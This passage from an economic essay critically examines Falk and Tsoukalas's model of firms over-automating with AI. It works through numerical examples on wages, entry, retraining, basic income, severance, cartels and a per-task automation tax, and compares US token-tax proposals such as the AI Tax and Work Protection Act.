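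In an appendix to the March version, Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which the wage falls by 5% of its original level for every ten percentage points of automation. The seven firms then automate 44% of their tasks instead of 65%. The cooperative optimum is 26%, so the gap between it and the firms' choice shrinks from 30 points to 18. A planner who gave workers' income a weight of 0.3 and profits 0.7 would allow only 4%. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that wage flexibility "changes when the externality bites, not whether it exists".

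The smaller gap does not raise workers' total income. At 44% automation the wage has fallen to 0.78, and workers' total income is 54% of what it was before AI, almost the same as when the wage stayed at 1 and firms automated 65%. More people keep their jobs, but the lower wage offsets the income this adds.

It is also doubtful that 26% automation is best for owners. "The AI Layoff Trap" calculates that figure as though a joint owner would take the wage as given, even though automation lowers the wage in its example. Each wage cut saves the owner money on the people who still have jobs, and only half of the pay those workers lose would have come back as sales. An owner who allowed for this would choose about 36% automation, which would raise profit per task by 0.109 from its starting level, compared with 0.101 at 26% and 0.104 at the 44% that separate firms choose. In this example, owners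 as a group therefore do slightly better at 44% than at the supposed optimum of 26%.

If wages fell faster, the gap could disappear. If they fell 9% for every ten points of automation, separate firms would choose about 35% automation and a joint owner about 37%, so firms would automate slightly less than is best for them as a group. The paper's central claim is that over-automation harms owners too, so testing it requires counting everything that affects their profits. That includes their gain from lower wages, which could otherwise reasonably be ignored because it is only money taken from workers. The proof that falling wages never close the gap works only because it leaves this gain out.

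Falling wages could also stop automation completely, but only if they fell almost to the cost of AI. With AI costing 0.30, seven firms would keep all their workers only if the wage fell to about 0.316. Everyone would have a job, but workers together would earn 32% of their original income, compared with 55% in the running example, where most of them are laid off. They would also spend less at the seven firms. If AI then became cheaper, wages would have to fall again to keep everyone employed.

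### New firms

Over-automation lowers profits, which might discourage new firms from entering. With fewer firms, each would bear more of the lost sales and have more reason to limit automation. To test this, Falk and Tsoukalas let firms enter the industry as long as their profit would cover a fixed entry cost. Their main proof assumes that fitting AI into a firm costs nothing, that workers spend all their income at these firms, and that each automated task loses the firms more in sales than it saves in costs. Under these assumptions, the firms would do best as a group if none of them automated.

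For example, suppose AI costs 0.80 and laid-off workers recover 30% of their wages. Each automated task saves 0.20 and removes 0.70 of sales, so the threshold is 3.5 firms. Firms keep all their workers unless there are at least four firms in the market, in which case they all automate everything and each ends up 0.50 worse off per unit of tasks. If outside demand totals 6, the outcome depends on the entry cost as follows.

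| Entry cost | Firms if AI did not exist | Firms with AI available | Automation rate | Profit per firm, before entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 3 | 0% | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 3.0 |

All firms automate when entry is cheap, because enough of them enter to take the industry past the threshold. If entry is expensive, too few enter for automation to be worthwhile, and AI makes no difference.

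At an entry cost of 1.2, a fourth firm could earn 1.5 if everyone kept their workers, enough to justify entering. But with four firms in the market, each would automate and earn only 1.0. The fourth firm therefore stays out, and the other three earn 2.0 each without laying anyone off. The threat of automation leaves the industry with three firms instead of five. Because each firm makes a fixed quantity, customers would notice the lower output.

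In two of the three cases, no firm automates, which is what a joint owner would want. So the proof shows that over-automation can survive free entry, and the June statement that free entry "cannot eliminate it" was too strong. In a second proof, which allows for integration costs, over-automation similarly persists if the number of firms that enter is above the threshold. In the running example, AI is so cheap that the threshold is only half a firm, so firms automate too much whenever at least two enter.

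The model's new firms differ a lot from AI start-ups, though. Each starts with a full set of jobs, decides how many to automate, and adds to workers' spending through the wages and replacement incomes that come with those jobs. A start-up that never employed many people would take sales from established firms without adding much to anyone's income. Such start-ups would probably reduce demand more than the model allows for.

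AI may also make it cheaper to start a business, which would fit the extra entry that Barwick and colleagues found on the Chinese platform. In the example above, if the entry cost fell from 1.2 to 0.8, a fourth firm would enter and the industry would go from no automation to full automation. Customers would get more goods, but every worker in the industry would lose their job.

### Price competition and tasks that depend on one another

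Firms in the model do not choose prices or quantities. Falk and Tsoukalas argue, informally and without a proof, that firms would still over-automate if they did.

In "The AI Layoff Trap", each firm bears a share of the demand it destroys equal to its share of sales. A company with 40% of sales bears 40% of that loss, and one with 5% bears 5%. If market shares stayed fixed, and the cost saving and integration cost were those of the running example, the large company would automate 56% of its tasks and the small one about 68%. Both would automate more than a joint owner would choose.

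But market shares would change, because a firm that cut its costs by automating could charge less or produce more and win customers from its rivals. If firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a firm that grows this way also bears more of the lost sales it causes, which partly offsets its reason to automate. The authors think the net effect probably depends on the details of the industry.

Competition on price raises a more serious problem for the paper's argument. If firms sold identical products and undercut one another freely, the price would fall until it just covered costs, and customers would get the whole benefit of cheaper production. Workers would still lose income and firms would still lose sales, but owners would have no profit to lose, so over-automation could not leave them worse off. A firm that kept its workers would have higher costs and would soon lose all its customers,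 as some popular accounts of the trap assume. Most real firms do make some profit, because their products differ at least a little, so their owners could be harmed, but how much they would lose is an open question.

The model also simplifies by treating tasks as independent of one another. In many firms they are not. A restaurant, for example, gains little from faster cooking if nobody can carry the plates. The authors expect such links to limit automation, because eliminating human tasks would reduce output, and so to reduce the excess without removing it. This is only partly convincing, because an automated task still gets done. If AI did every task exactly as well as a person, as in the running example, the links between tasks would not matter.

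Links between tasks matter more when AI is much better at some tasks than at others. If AI writes code five times as fast but people still have to check it, the company will not release software five times as fast, and the people who check it become more valuable. The extra AI output would then win few sales from rivals, so the Red Queen effect would be weak while checking remained slow. If AI instead did a task worse than a person and spoiled everyone else's work, firms would have a reason to keep workers whatever happened to their customers' incomes.

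## Retraining, basic income, profit taxes, worker shares and bargaining

A government might try to reduce automation to the cooperative optimum if market forces do not. In the March version, Falk and Tsoukalas judge several familiar policies by whether each changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. A policy that adds the same amount to profit at every automation rate does not change that gain, so the automation rate in the running example stays at 65%. Similarly, inheriting $10,000 makes a café owner richer but does not make opening for an extra hour more profitable.

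The test is deliberately narrow. It compares each policy's result with the 35% that suits owners best, and leaves out workers' incomes and side effects such as the cost of running the policy. A policy that fails the test can still be worth having if it keeps people out of poverty.

### Retraining and wage insurance

Retraining can help a laid-off worker find a better-paid job. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when the new job pays less than the old one. Both raise the income replacement rate (η), so each layoff costs the firms less in sales. The next table varies η and keeps everything else in the running example fixed.

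| Income replacement rate (η) | What firms choose | Cooperative optimum | Wedge (percentage points) | Worker income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.9% | 20% | 42.9 | 0.37 |
| 0.30 | 65% | 35% | 30 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 67.1% | 50% | 17.1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 1 |
| 1.20 | 71.4% | 80% | −8.6 | 1.14 |

Raising η from 0.30 to 0.60 cuts the wedge from 30 points to about 17 and removes two-thirds of the lost profit. The wedge narrows because owners as a group can now gain from another 15 points of automation. Firms also automate slightly more, because each now loses about 0.03 in sales per task it automates instead of 0.05. More workers are therefore laid off, though those laid off are much better off than before.

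The March abstract lists upskilling among the policies that cannot eliminate excess automation, but this is true only when η is below 1. When η is 1.20, firms stop automating at 71%, although they would jointly do better at 80%, so the remedy would be a subsidy for automation. Falk and Tsoukalas consider this a much less pressing problem because laid-off workers would then be earning more than before.

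The model treats a dollar of benefits and a dollar of new wages alike, but the effect of benefits on sales depends on who pays for them. Owners in the basic model spend nothing at these firms, so benefits paid out of profits bring back lost sales. If the government instead taxed workers who still had jobs, they would spend less, and the firms would sell no more than before. One reason to prefer retraining, if it works, is that people in new jobs produce something, while benefits leave them idle.

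The main American precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, created more than 60 years ago for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It failed to reach many of those workers, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) by Equitable Growth, a Washington research organisation. Only 37% of trainees found work in the occupation they had trained for, Meyers and Besanko report in *Adjusting to Automation*, although others may have found different work. Solon concludes in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition* that past efforts of this kind did little for workers and raised costs for everyone else.

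The programme's wage insurance has a better record. It covered part of the difference between workers' old and new pay for two years, and the people who received it returned to work sooner and paid enough extra tax to cover its cost. But few people received it, and a much larger programme might do less for each of them. If thousands of former call-centre workers trained for the same occupation, they would compete for the same vacancies.

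Several current proposals adapt these ideas to AI. In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu proposes two tiers of support, because nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate or for how long. The first, AI Adjustment Insurance, would offer longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance to workers displaced by AI. If the jobs do not come back, the second tier would provide a cash payment to everyone, funded by a small tax on the digital sector. In the model's terms, the insurance would raise η and the cash payment would be a basic income. Generous benefits might discourage people from looking for work, but Marinescu argues that this matters less when jobs are scarce across the economy.

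The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centre-left think tank, puts training first and adds federal wage insurance, a national minimum for unemployment benefits, and help that expands automatically when layoffs surge. Robert Litan of the Brookings Institution estimates the cost of a similar idea in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the scale of job losses is no reason to delay.

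Insurance raises η only for people who collect it. In 2022, almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed Americans did not apply for unemployment benefits, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. A new benefit worth 30% of the old wage would raise η from 0.30 to 0.60 if every laid-off worker received it. If only a quarter did, η would rise to 0.375, and the wedge would shrink to about 27 points instead of 17.

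### Universal basic income

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they have a job. Falk and Tsoukalas assume it comes from general government revenue, so they model it as a constant added to customers' spending. If it raised each firm's sales by 0.10 per task, profit would be 0.10 higher at every automation rate, and firms would still choose 65%. Workers would have more to live on and owners would earn more, but the number of layoffs would not change.

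A basic income could even make over-automation worse, because higher profits attract new firms. The effect is small in the running example, where going from seven firms to ten would widen the wedge only from 30 points to 31.5. It is larger when an industry is close to the threshold at which firms start to automate. In the earlier example where an entry cost of 1.2 kept a fourth firm out, a basic income that raised outside demand from 6 to 6.8 would allow that firm to enter, and all four would automate everything.

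The best-known objection to this treatment of basic income comes from Scott Santens, a writer who campaigns for the policy. In *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, he argues that the study found no effect on firms' behaviour because it defined basic income in a way that ruled one out. *The AI Layoff Trap* does warn that its results "should not be read as a verdict on all UBI designs", and Santens thinks this caveat should have been the headline.

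The result follows directly from the assumption, but the assumption isn't arbitrary. Someone who receives $1,000 a month both before and after a layoff still loses the whole wage, and firms still lose whatever part of it that person spent with them. To make layoffs less costly for firms, a basic income has to change what people do after they lose their jobs. Santens says it would, because people with a secure income could afford to retrain, wait for a good job or start a business, all of which would raise η.

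The evidence so far suggests a small effect. The Daily Economy's *What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show* covers American pilots that paid an average of $616 a month. In the 30 randomised pilots with published employment results, employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, though many of the studies are weak, according to the article. If η rose by the same amount, the wedge would narrow by about a third of a point.

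Santens also cites research by Marinescu and Damon Jones on Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. They found no effect on total employment and a small increase in part-time work. This is good evidence that a modest basic income does not make people stop working, but it gives little reason to expect a large rise in η. However, employment figures do not show whether people found better jobs, and a larger and permanent payment might have a different effect.

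The paper's objection to basic income is weaker against the dividend Santens proposes, because that dividend would grow as firms automated. Suppose each automated task added 0.30 to the total paid out. If recipients spent half of it at the seven firms, as workers do, sales would recover by 0.15, and each layoff would cost the firms 0.20 instead of 0.35. The wedge would shrink to 17 points, exactly as if η had risen to 0.60, even if most of the money went to people who still had jobs. A basic income can therefore pass the paper's test if its size depends on how much firms automate.

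Santens also argues that people with a secure income might pay extra for things made by people, such as live music or handmade goods. Firms would then gain less from automating, because they would lose that premium. The model cannot include this, because customers in it see no difference between what people and AI produce.

The two sides agree in part. Falk and Tsoukalas call basic income a complement to an automation tax, and Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, accepts such a tax but would give companies ways to avoid paying it, such as adopting a four-day week at full pay. But Santens does not want to slow automation, and attributes the harm to making people's income depend on having a job. The model partly supports this view. If lost wages were fully replaced, firms would automate 70% of their tasks, which would also be best for owners.

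However, replacing the income would not give people anything to do. Gene Sperling, a former economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, objects to basic income for this reason in *On AI* (2026). He says its Silicon Valley supporters offered it as a way to live with permanently higher joblessness, and he wants governments to aim for full employment instead.

### Profit taxes

A tax on profits from automation would not change how much firms choose to automate. With a 20% tax, a firm keeps 80% of its profit whatever automation rate it chooses, so the most profitable rate stays the same. For example, a firm that moves from 35% to 65% while its rivals stay at 35% gains 0.036 per task instead of 0.045, which is still enough reason to move. The government could use the revenue to support laid-off workers, which would raise η, but money from another source would do the same.

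This result assumes that firms can deduct all their automation costs from taxable profit, as they deduct wages. If they could not deduct integration costs, a 20% tax would reduce a firm's gain from automating a task from 0.65 to 0.52, but the firm would still pay the full cost of integration. It would then automate 52% of its tasks, and a tax of about 46% would reduce automation to the cooperative optimum. More generous deductions would increase automation. If a firm paying the 20% tax could deduct one and a half times its integration costs, it would automate 74% of its tasks.

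The United States taxes labour at an effective rate of 25.5% but software and equipment at only 5%, according to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), which draws on work by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo. A neutral profit tax would leave this difference in place. Lower taxes on labour, however, would change how much firms automate. If lower taxes cut the cost of employing someone from 1 to 0.90 without reducing take-home pay, automating a task would save only 0.60, and the seven firms would automate 55% of their tasks.

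### Shares in profits

Workers who owned part of their companies would receive some of the gains from automation and spend some of that money. In the paper's version, every firm pays workers a fixed share of its profits, and they spend the same proportion of this income at the seven firms as they do of their wages.

This makes firms slightly more cautious. When a layoff reduces sales, it also reduces profits, so workers receive smaller profit shares and cut their spending again. Each firm therefore loses a little more from its own automation than it did before. With N firms and a profit share of ε, each behaves as though the number of firms were only

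N − λε(N − 1)

If the seven firms paid out 20% of their profits, this number would be 6.4, and they would automate 64.5% of their tasks instead of 65%. If they paid out all their profits, it would be 4, and they would automate 61%. The wedge barely narrows in this example. Falk and Tsoukalas say that profit shares narrow it but cannot close it unless workers spend all their income at these firms.

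Profit shares would do far more for workers' incomes. Assuming the outside demand used in the paper's charts and one unit of tasks per firm, a 20% share would raise workers' total income from 55% of its original level to about 76%. This is another policy that looks worse by the paper's test than many people would judge it to be.

In the model, no firm would share its profits voluntarily. For every dollar a firm paid out, workers would spend 50 cents across the seven firms, so that firm would get back only about 7 cents. A government would have to require profit sharing. Some real companies do share profits, but usually to motivate or keep staff, reasons the model leaves out.

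The paper cites Martin Weitzman's work on profit sharing, but he proposed replacing part of the fixed wage with a share of the company's earnings, rather than adding the share on top. A firm would then save less by laying someone off, so this kind of profit sharing could slow automation directly. However, workers' incomes would be less certain.

### Bargaining over severance pay

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can sometimes deal with an externality without a tax. If a workshop's noise disturbs the doctor next door, one can pay the other to move or put up with it, as long as their rights are clear and bargaining costs little. A recent variant for AI would give each worker an AI agent to bargain for them, backed by property rights over the data used to train AI systems.

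Suppose workers negotiate severance pay of 0.20 for each automated task. The firm's saving falls from 0.70 to 0.50. Laid-off workers spend half of the severance at the seven firms, so the demand loss falls from 0.35 to 0.25. Firms then automate 46% of their tasks. A single owner paying the same severance would automate 25%, which leaves a wedge of 21 points. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that severance narrows the wedge but closes it only if it replaces all the lost income.

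That conclusion understates the benefit of severance, because severance also lowers the cooperative optimum used for comparison. Severance of about 0.32 would reduce automation at the seven firms to 35% of tasks, the original cooperative optimum. Workers' income would be 87% of its starting level instead of 55%, and profit would be only about 0.01 per task lower than without severance. Customers would cover part of the cost through higher prices. The firms would still be over-automating according to the formula, because owners who had to pay this severance would jointly prefer to automate only 19% of their tasks. But severance would prevent as many layoffs as a tax that achieved the original optimum, and the money would go to the people laid off.

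Falk and Tsoukalas also argue that bargaining inside a firm involves the wrong people. The lost sales hurt the owners of rival firms, who have no part in the negotiations, while workers who keep their jobs at those firms earn as much as before. This explains why a firm and its workers would not aim for the rate that suits all the owners, but they could still reach that rate, since a worker who stands to lose 0.70 has good reason to ask for 0.32.

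Whether workers could get severance depends on their bargaining power. Hertel-Fernandez (2026) notes in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that American union membership is at a historic low, and proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining to bring them into contact with more workers. If this strengthened unions, the severance they could win might affect automation more than the retraining would.

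Some employers already pay a weak form of severance charge, because their social insurance contributions rise when they lay people off. But AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that these increases often have caps, so companies with many layoffs may not pay the full cost. Once a company reaches the cap, further layoffs don't raise its contributions, so the charge stops discouraging layoffs at the companies that lay off the most people.

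### Agreements among firms

Since the lost sales fall on other firms, an agreement among firms would address the problem more directly. A group of M firms that maximised its members' combined profit would take account of M/N of the demand loss and automate

(s − Mℓ/N)/k

Four of the seven firms would therefore automate 50% of their tasks, still well above the optimum of 35%. The other three would stay at 65%. The table compares each firm's profit with what it would earn without the pact.

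| Firms in the pact | Members automate | Member's gain per task | Outsider's gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 55% | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| 6 | 40% | 0.031 | 0.075 |
| 7 | 35% | 0.045 | – |

Everyone gains from a pact, but outsiders gain more than members because they benefit from the members' restraint without automating less themselves. In a pact of four, each member gains 0.011. If one left and the other three moved to the 55% automation that suits a group of three, the firm that left would gain 0.015. A firm would also be better off leaving any larger pact, as long as the remaining members kept the pact going. The largest pact that could survive has three firms, and its members would reduce automation only to 55%.

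All seven firms might do better by agreeing that the whole pact ends if anyone breaks it. A firm that secretly moved from 35% to 65% would gain 0.045 per task until the others found out. The others would then move to 65% too, leaving the firm 0.045 worse off than under the pact from then on. If the firms made this choice every year, one that cared about future profits nearly as much as current ones would keep its promise. The paper's proof that firms always break such agreements applies to a single decision, so it does not rule this out.

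Falk and Tsoukalas give practical reasons to doubt that such a threat would work. Rivals cannot easily observe how much of a firm's work AI does, and cheating is harder to detect when there are many firms. Much of the spending on AI is also irreversible, so punishing a firm does not undo its automation, and firms that waited may already have lost customers. Automation is hardest to spot when a company quietly stops replacing people who leave. Mass layoffs are much harder to hide, so a pact against them might last longer in an industry with a few large firms.

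Even then, the firms might be breaking the law. Automating less would keep their prices higher, by about 6% using the values in the paper's charts. Competition authorities usually treat an agreement among rivals that keeps prices up as a cartel. A government could exempt the agreement and enforce it, but it would need to measure each firm's automation, as it would if it taxed automation.

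## A tax on each automated task

Falk and Tsoukalas would let each firm choose its own automation rate but charge it for every task it hands to AI. The charge equals the sales its rivals lose as a result. In the running example, automating a task costs the seven firms 0.35 in sales. The firm that automates it bears 0.05 of this and the other six bear 0.30, so the tax is 0.30 per task. With N firms, the formula is:

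automation tax = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

Without the tax, a firm gains 0.65 from automating a task, before integration costs. The tax reduces this gain to 0.35, so the firm stops automating when the integration cost reaches 0.35, which happens at 35% automation, the cooperative optimum. The tax also produces the cooperative optimum for other values. A firm that pays a tax of τ per automated task automates (s − τ − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. Substituting the formula above for τ gives (s − ℓ)/k, the rate that a single owner of all the firms would choose.

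Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week and AI could do the job for $300. The tax would be $300 a week, which is 30% of the wage and 43% of what the firm saves by using AI. It would double the cost of having AI do the job.

The government would not need to know how much AI costs or how hard it is to install, because firms already consider both when they decide how much to automate. If AI were so cheap and easy to install that a single owner of all seven firms would automate everything, the separate firms would do the same and pay the tax, which would then raise money without saving any jobs.

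The rate has to be higher if AI also produces more than a worker, since firms then automate partly to take customers from one another. In the earlier example, where AI produces 20% more and outside demand is 0.5 per task, a firm at the cooperative optimum could take about 0.14 in sales from its rivals by automating one more task. The tax would have to be about 0.44 to remove that incentive. This extra charge is harder to justify than the basic one, because it is based on the assumption that the additional output never enlarges the market. If the market does grow as a result, the tax would discourage firms from making things people want to buy.

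The rate should fall as laid-off workers find new work. If new jobs and transfers replaced 60% of their lost wages instead of 30%, the tax would be about 0.17, and at 100% it would be zero. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore think the tax could be temporary, especially if it paid for retraining. They cite research by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles in which the best tax on robots falls to zero as displaced workers retire and younger people choose their occupations knowing what robots can do. But the layoff model covers a single period, so it cannot predict how long the decline would take. If AI learned new jobs faster than people did, the tax might have to rise instead.

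### Where the money goes

At 35% automation, the tax raises an average of 0.105 per task across all of a firm's tasks, automated or not. The next table shows how three uses of this money would affect owners and workers in the running example.

| | Automation rate | Change in profit per task since before AI | Worker income, as a share of its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 65% | +0.016 | 0.545 |
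| Tax, and the government keeps the money | 35% | −0.044 | 0.755 |
| Tax, and firms get the money back as fixed sums | 35% | +0.061 | 0.755 |
| Tax, and laid-off workers get the money | 37% | +0.005 | 0.851 |

Owners gain from the tax only if the government returns more than about 57% of the revenue to them. If it keeps all the revenue, they are worse off than they would be without the tax, and worse off than they were before AI.

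The refunds must not depend on how much tax a firm pays. If the government divided the revenue equally among the seven firms, each would expect to get back a seventh of its own payments. The tax would then discourage automation less, and automation would fall only to 39%. The government could correct this by raising the rate to 0.35, the whole demand loss per task.

Refunds to firms leave laid-off workers with nothing extra, which Falk and Tsoukalas see as a drawback. They would prefer a mix of direct payments in the short run and retraining in the long run, because generous payments alone might discourage people from looking for work. In the March version, they add that a firm's incentive does not depend on where the revenue goes, which is nearly right. If laid-off workers received the money, they would spend half of it at the seven firms. Each firm would then lose slightly less in sales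 by automating a task, and firms would automate 37% of their tasks instead of 35%.

Paying the money to laid-off workers raises total worker income from about 55% to 85% of its starting level and leaves owners only about 0.01 per task worse off than with no tax. Many people would probably prefer this to the refund, even though not everyone gains.

### How accurate the rate must be

Falk and Tsoukalas argue that even an imprecise tax would help, because firms would drop the most wasteful automation first. The running example supports this over a wide range of rates. With refunds to firms, a tax of either 0.15, half the correct rate, or 0.45 would recover three-quarters of the lost profit. Owners would do as badly as with no tax only once the rate reached 0.60, twice the correct rate, because firms would then automate just 5% of their tasks.

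That is less reassuring when the government doesn't know how quickly people will find work. Suppose it sets the tax at 0.30 because it expects laid-off workers to recover 30% of their wages. If they actually recover 65%, the correct rate is 0.15 and the tax does owners no good. If they recover everything, no tax was needed, and it wastes 0.045 per task, as much as it would have gained if the estimate had been right. Measuring recovery properly means following people's earnings for years after a layoff, but the government would have to set the rate at the beginning.

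According to the March version, the government needs only data about an industry to set its tax rate. But the rate depends heavily on which firms count as "the industry", because that determines the spending share. If seven firms together receive 5% of workers' income, the tax on each automated task is 0.03. If the tax covers the whole economy, with many firms that together receive 90% of workers' income, it is about 0.63, and firms would automate only about 7% of their tasks. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that looking at one industry understates the harm, because people who lose their jobs also spend less elsewhere. A government that applied their formula industry by industry would therefore set every rate too low.

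### Identifying automated tasks

In the model, each automated task replaces one worker, so anyone who could count the automated tasks could calculate the tax. Those tasks are harder to count in a real office. A law firm might use AI to draft contracts in half the time, keep all its paralegals this year and hire one fewer next year. It isn't obvious how many tasks the firm has automated, or when.

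Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a tax authority can demand information that rival firms cannot. It could require companies to report their automation and check the reports against payroll records and purchases of AI. These checks would catch a company that claimed to use no AI, but they would not reliably show what the AI had replaced. Payroll records show that a company has fewer employees, but they don't show why. A company that cut staff because it lost its biggest customer in the year it bought an AI system would look much like one that had replaced its staff with AI.

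Two bills in the United States Congress would at least provide better information about layoffs linked to AI. One would require federal agencies and big companies to report them, and the other would improve the tracking of layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Employers might report fairly honestly as long as their answers had no consequences. But if naming AI as the cause added $300 a week to the cost of each lost job, many employers would give a different reason.

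A tax triggered by layoffs would also miss jobs that disappear without a layoff. A company could wait for people to leave and not replace them, and a start-up could use AI from its first day without employing anyone. The start-up would then have a tax advantage over an established company that laid people off to automate the same work.

A legal ban on dismissing people because AI can do their jobs would raise the same problem of proof, and it would also block worthwhile automation. If the ban worked perfectly in the running example, workers would keep all their income, but owners would lose the small gain of 0.016 per task that they make in the trap. If employers could still leave vacancies unfilled, the ban would mostly slow automation down.

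In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) compare several ways to tax automation. They say taxes triggered by automation-related layoffs would be hard to audit, and that it would be much easier to audit taxes on *tokens*, the small pieces of text in which AI companies usually measure and bill usage. Under their plan, the cloud companies that run AI models would check token counts for the government. If they could not verify a count from outside, they would apply a rate based on average use, and if that failed, they would inspect the model's workings.

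This might produce an accurate count of tokens, but tokens are a poor measure of lost jobs. A nurse who treats more patients with the help of AI uses tokens without replacing anyone. Two AI systems might also use very different numbers of tokens for the same task. Irwin and colleagues themselves note that the same sentence takes a different number of tokens in different languages.

### Work that moves abroad

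If only one country taxed automation, the tax might drive automation abroad. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest an international agreement or a *border adjustment*, a charge on imports like the ones used in carbon policy. Carbon charges usually apply to goods such as steel, which pass through customs and come from plants where inspectors can estimate emissions. A foreign call centre's work arrives over the internet, and the tax authority would have to find out whether people or AI had answered the phones.

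Even if it could, the tax might send the work to people abroad instead. Suppose a foreign contractor would do a task for 0.50 and AI would do it for 0.30, with no setup costs for either. Without the tax, the firm uses AI. With the tax, AI costs 0.60, so the firm hires the contractor. The domestic worker still loses the job, domestic firms still lose 0.35 in sales, and the government collects nothing. To prevent this, the border charge would also have to cover work done by people, which would make it a general tariff on services.

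Moving the computers abroad is less of a problem for the paper's tax than for taxes on AI companies and data centres, because the employer pays the paper's tax wherever the AI runs. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that researchers at the Tax Foundation warn that two Senate proposals to reduce tax breaks for American data centres could push investment overseas. A token tax could avoid some of this by taxing AI where people use it, as Irwin and colleagues recommend, but the government would then need to track payments to foreign providers.

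*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) is mainly concerned with profit that leaves the country. It simulates an economy in which AI gradually takes over work and foreign companies charge licence fees for the AI they own. Corporate, robot, compute and token taxes largely miss these fees, but a levy on AI revenue earned in the country or a tax withheld from payments abroad reaches them. The fees are about an eighth of output in the main simulations, but could grow to a quarter or more if AI companies gained pricing power and took over whole jobs.

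The simulation cannot test the layoff trap, because it assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can, regardless of consumer demand. But it shows why a country such as the United Kingdom might want two taxes. A tax on British employers could slow automation, but it might not capture much of a foreign AI company's profit. Taxing licence fees as well could capture some of that profit, though the second tax might not protect many jobs.

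A foreign AI company with pricing power might also cut its prices to keep customers, which the layoff model does not allow for. If it absorbed half of the 0.30 tax, firms would automate 50% of their tasks instead of 35%. The government would in effect tax some of the company's profit, but it would need a higher tax to reduce automation to the optimum.

### The taxes that politicians have proposed

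*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) distinguishes taxes that discourage harm from taxes that redistribute gains or pay for regulation. American politicians have proposed taxes for all three purposes. Taxes also have a practical advantage in the United States, because Congress can pass them through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A tax's effect on the layoff trap depends on how much it adds to the cost of automating one more task.

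The AI Tax and Work Protection Act would at first add very little to the cost of an automated task. Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced it on 6 August 2026, and it went to two House committees, according to the U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) record. It would charge large AI companies the greater of 2% of the value of their tokens and 3% of their AI revenue, and the rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. If the companies passed on the full 3% tax, a task that costs 0.30 would cost 0.009 more, and firms would automate about 64% of their tasks instead of 65%. The rate would have to reach 100% to have the same effect as the tax in the paper.

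Linking the rate to unemployment makes some sense in the paper's model, since laid-off workers recover less income when jobs are scarce. But unemployment also rises in recessions unrelated to AI, and the tax would rise with it. The bill comes closest to the paper's idea in its treatment of *open-weight models*, which companies can download and run themselves. A company would pay the tax if it used such a model to reduce workforce costs, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). The tax authority would then have to decide which uses of AI replace workers.

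The bill would spend the money on public jobs in areas such as housing and child care. These jobs would reduce the waste of leaving people idle by giving them new work, whereas a tax on automation alone does so only by keeping them in their old jobs. Scale is again the problem. In the running example, a 3% tax on the AI that replaces workers would raise only about 1.3% of the income those workers lose. The actual tax would raise more because it would also apply to other uses of AI.

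Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, also suggested taxing tokens, with a 10% surcharge on what companies pay for them, and the investor Mark Cuban suggested a fixed charge per token. A percentage tax shrinks as AI gets cheaper, although the spending lost with each job does not. If the cost of AI fell from 0.30 to 0.10, Weinberg's tax would fall from 0.03 to 0.01 per task. Dave Friedman, as reported by Wossnig, criticizes the fixed charge because token prices have been falling about two-hundred-fold a year, so a charge that was modest at first could soon be many times the price. Friedman also points out that AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, and could reduce the count without changing the service. Casar would therefore measure computing power as well.

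Some token taxes would not affect companies' automation. Irwin and colleagues would tax AI that consumers use but exempt AI that businesses buy for their own work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, likewise separate services for final consumers from productive investment. This distinction makes sense for a tax meant to raise revenue, because taxing businesses' tools can make production less efficient. But it would also exempt AI that replaces a company's accountants. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* includes the alternative of extending value-added tax to more digital services. That would usually have the same limitation, since businesses can generally reclaim value-added tax on their purchases.

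Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, proposes a token tax that does apply to firms. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, published in September 2026, he recommends starting with a low rate and raising it with experience. This would limit the damage from a mistaken estimate, but firms might automate a great deal before the rate was high enough to matter. Rajan thinks a tax credit for companies that train workers would be even more valuable. Companies could use a third of the credit in each year that the worker stayed employed.

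The worker would not necessarily have to stay with the company that trained them. The credit would therefore reward companies whose former employees found other jobs, as well as companies that kept their staff. In the model's terms, it would encourage firms to raise the income replacement rate, which they otherwise have little reason to do. Rajan also suggests that governments could let companies use the credit only against their token tax, so that it would go to companies that use AI.

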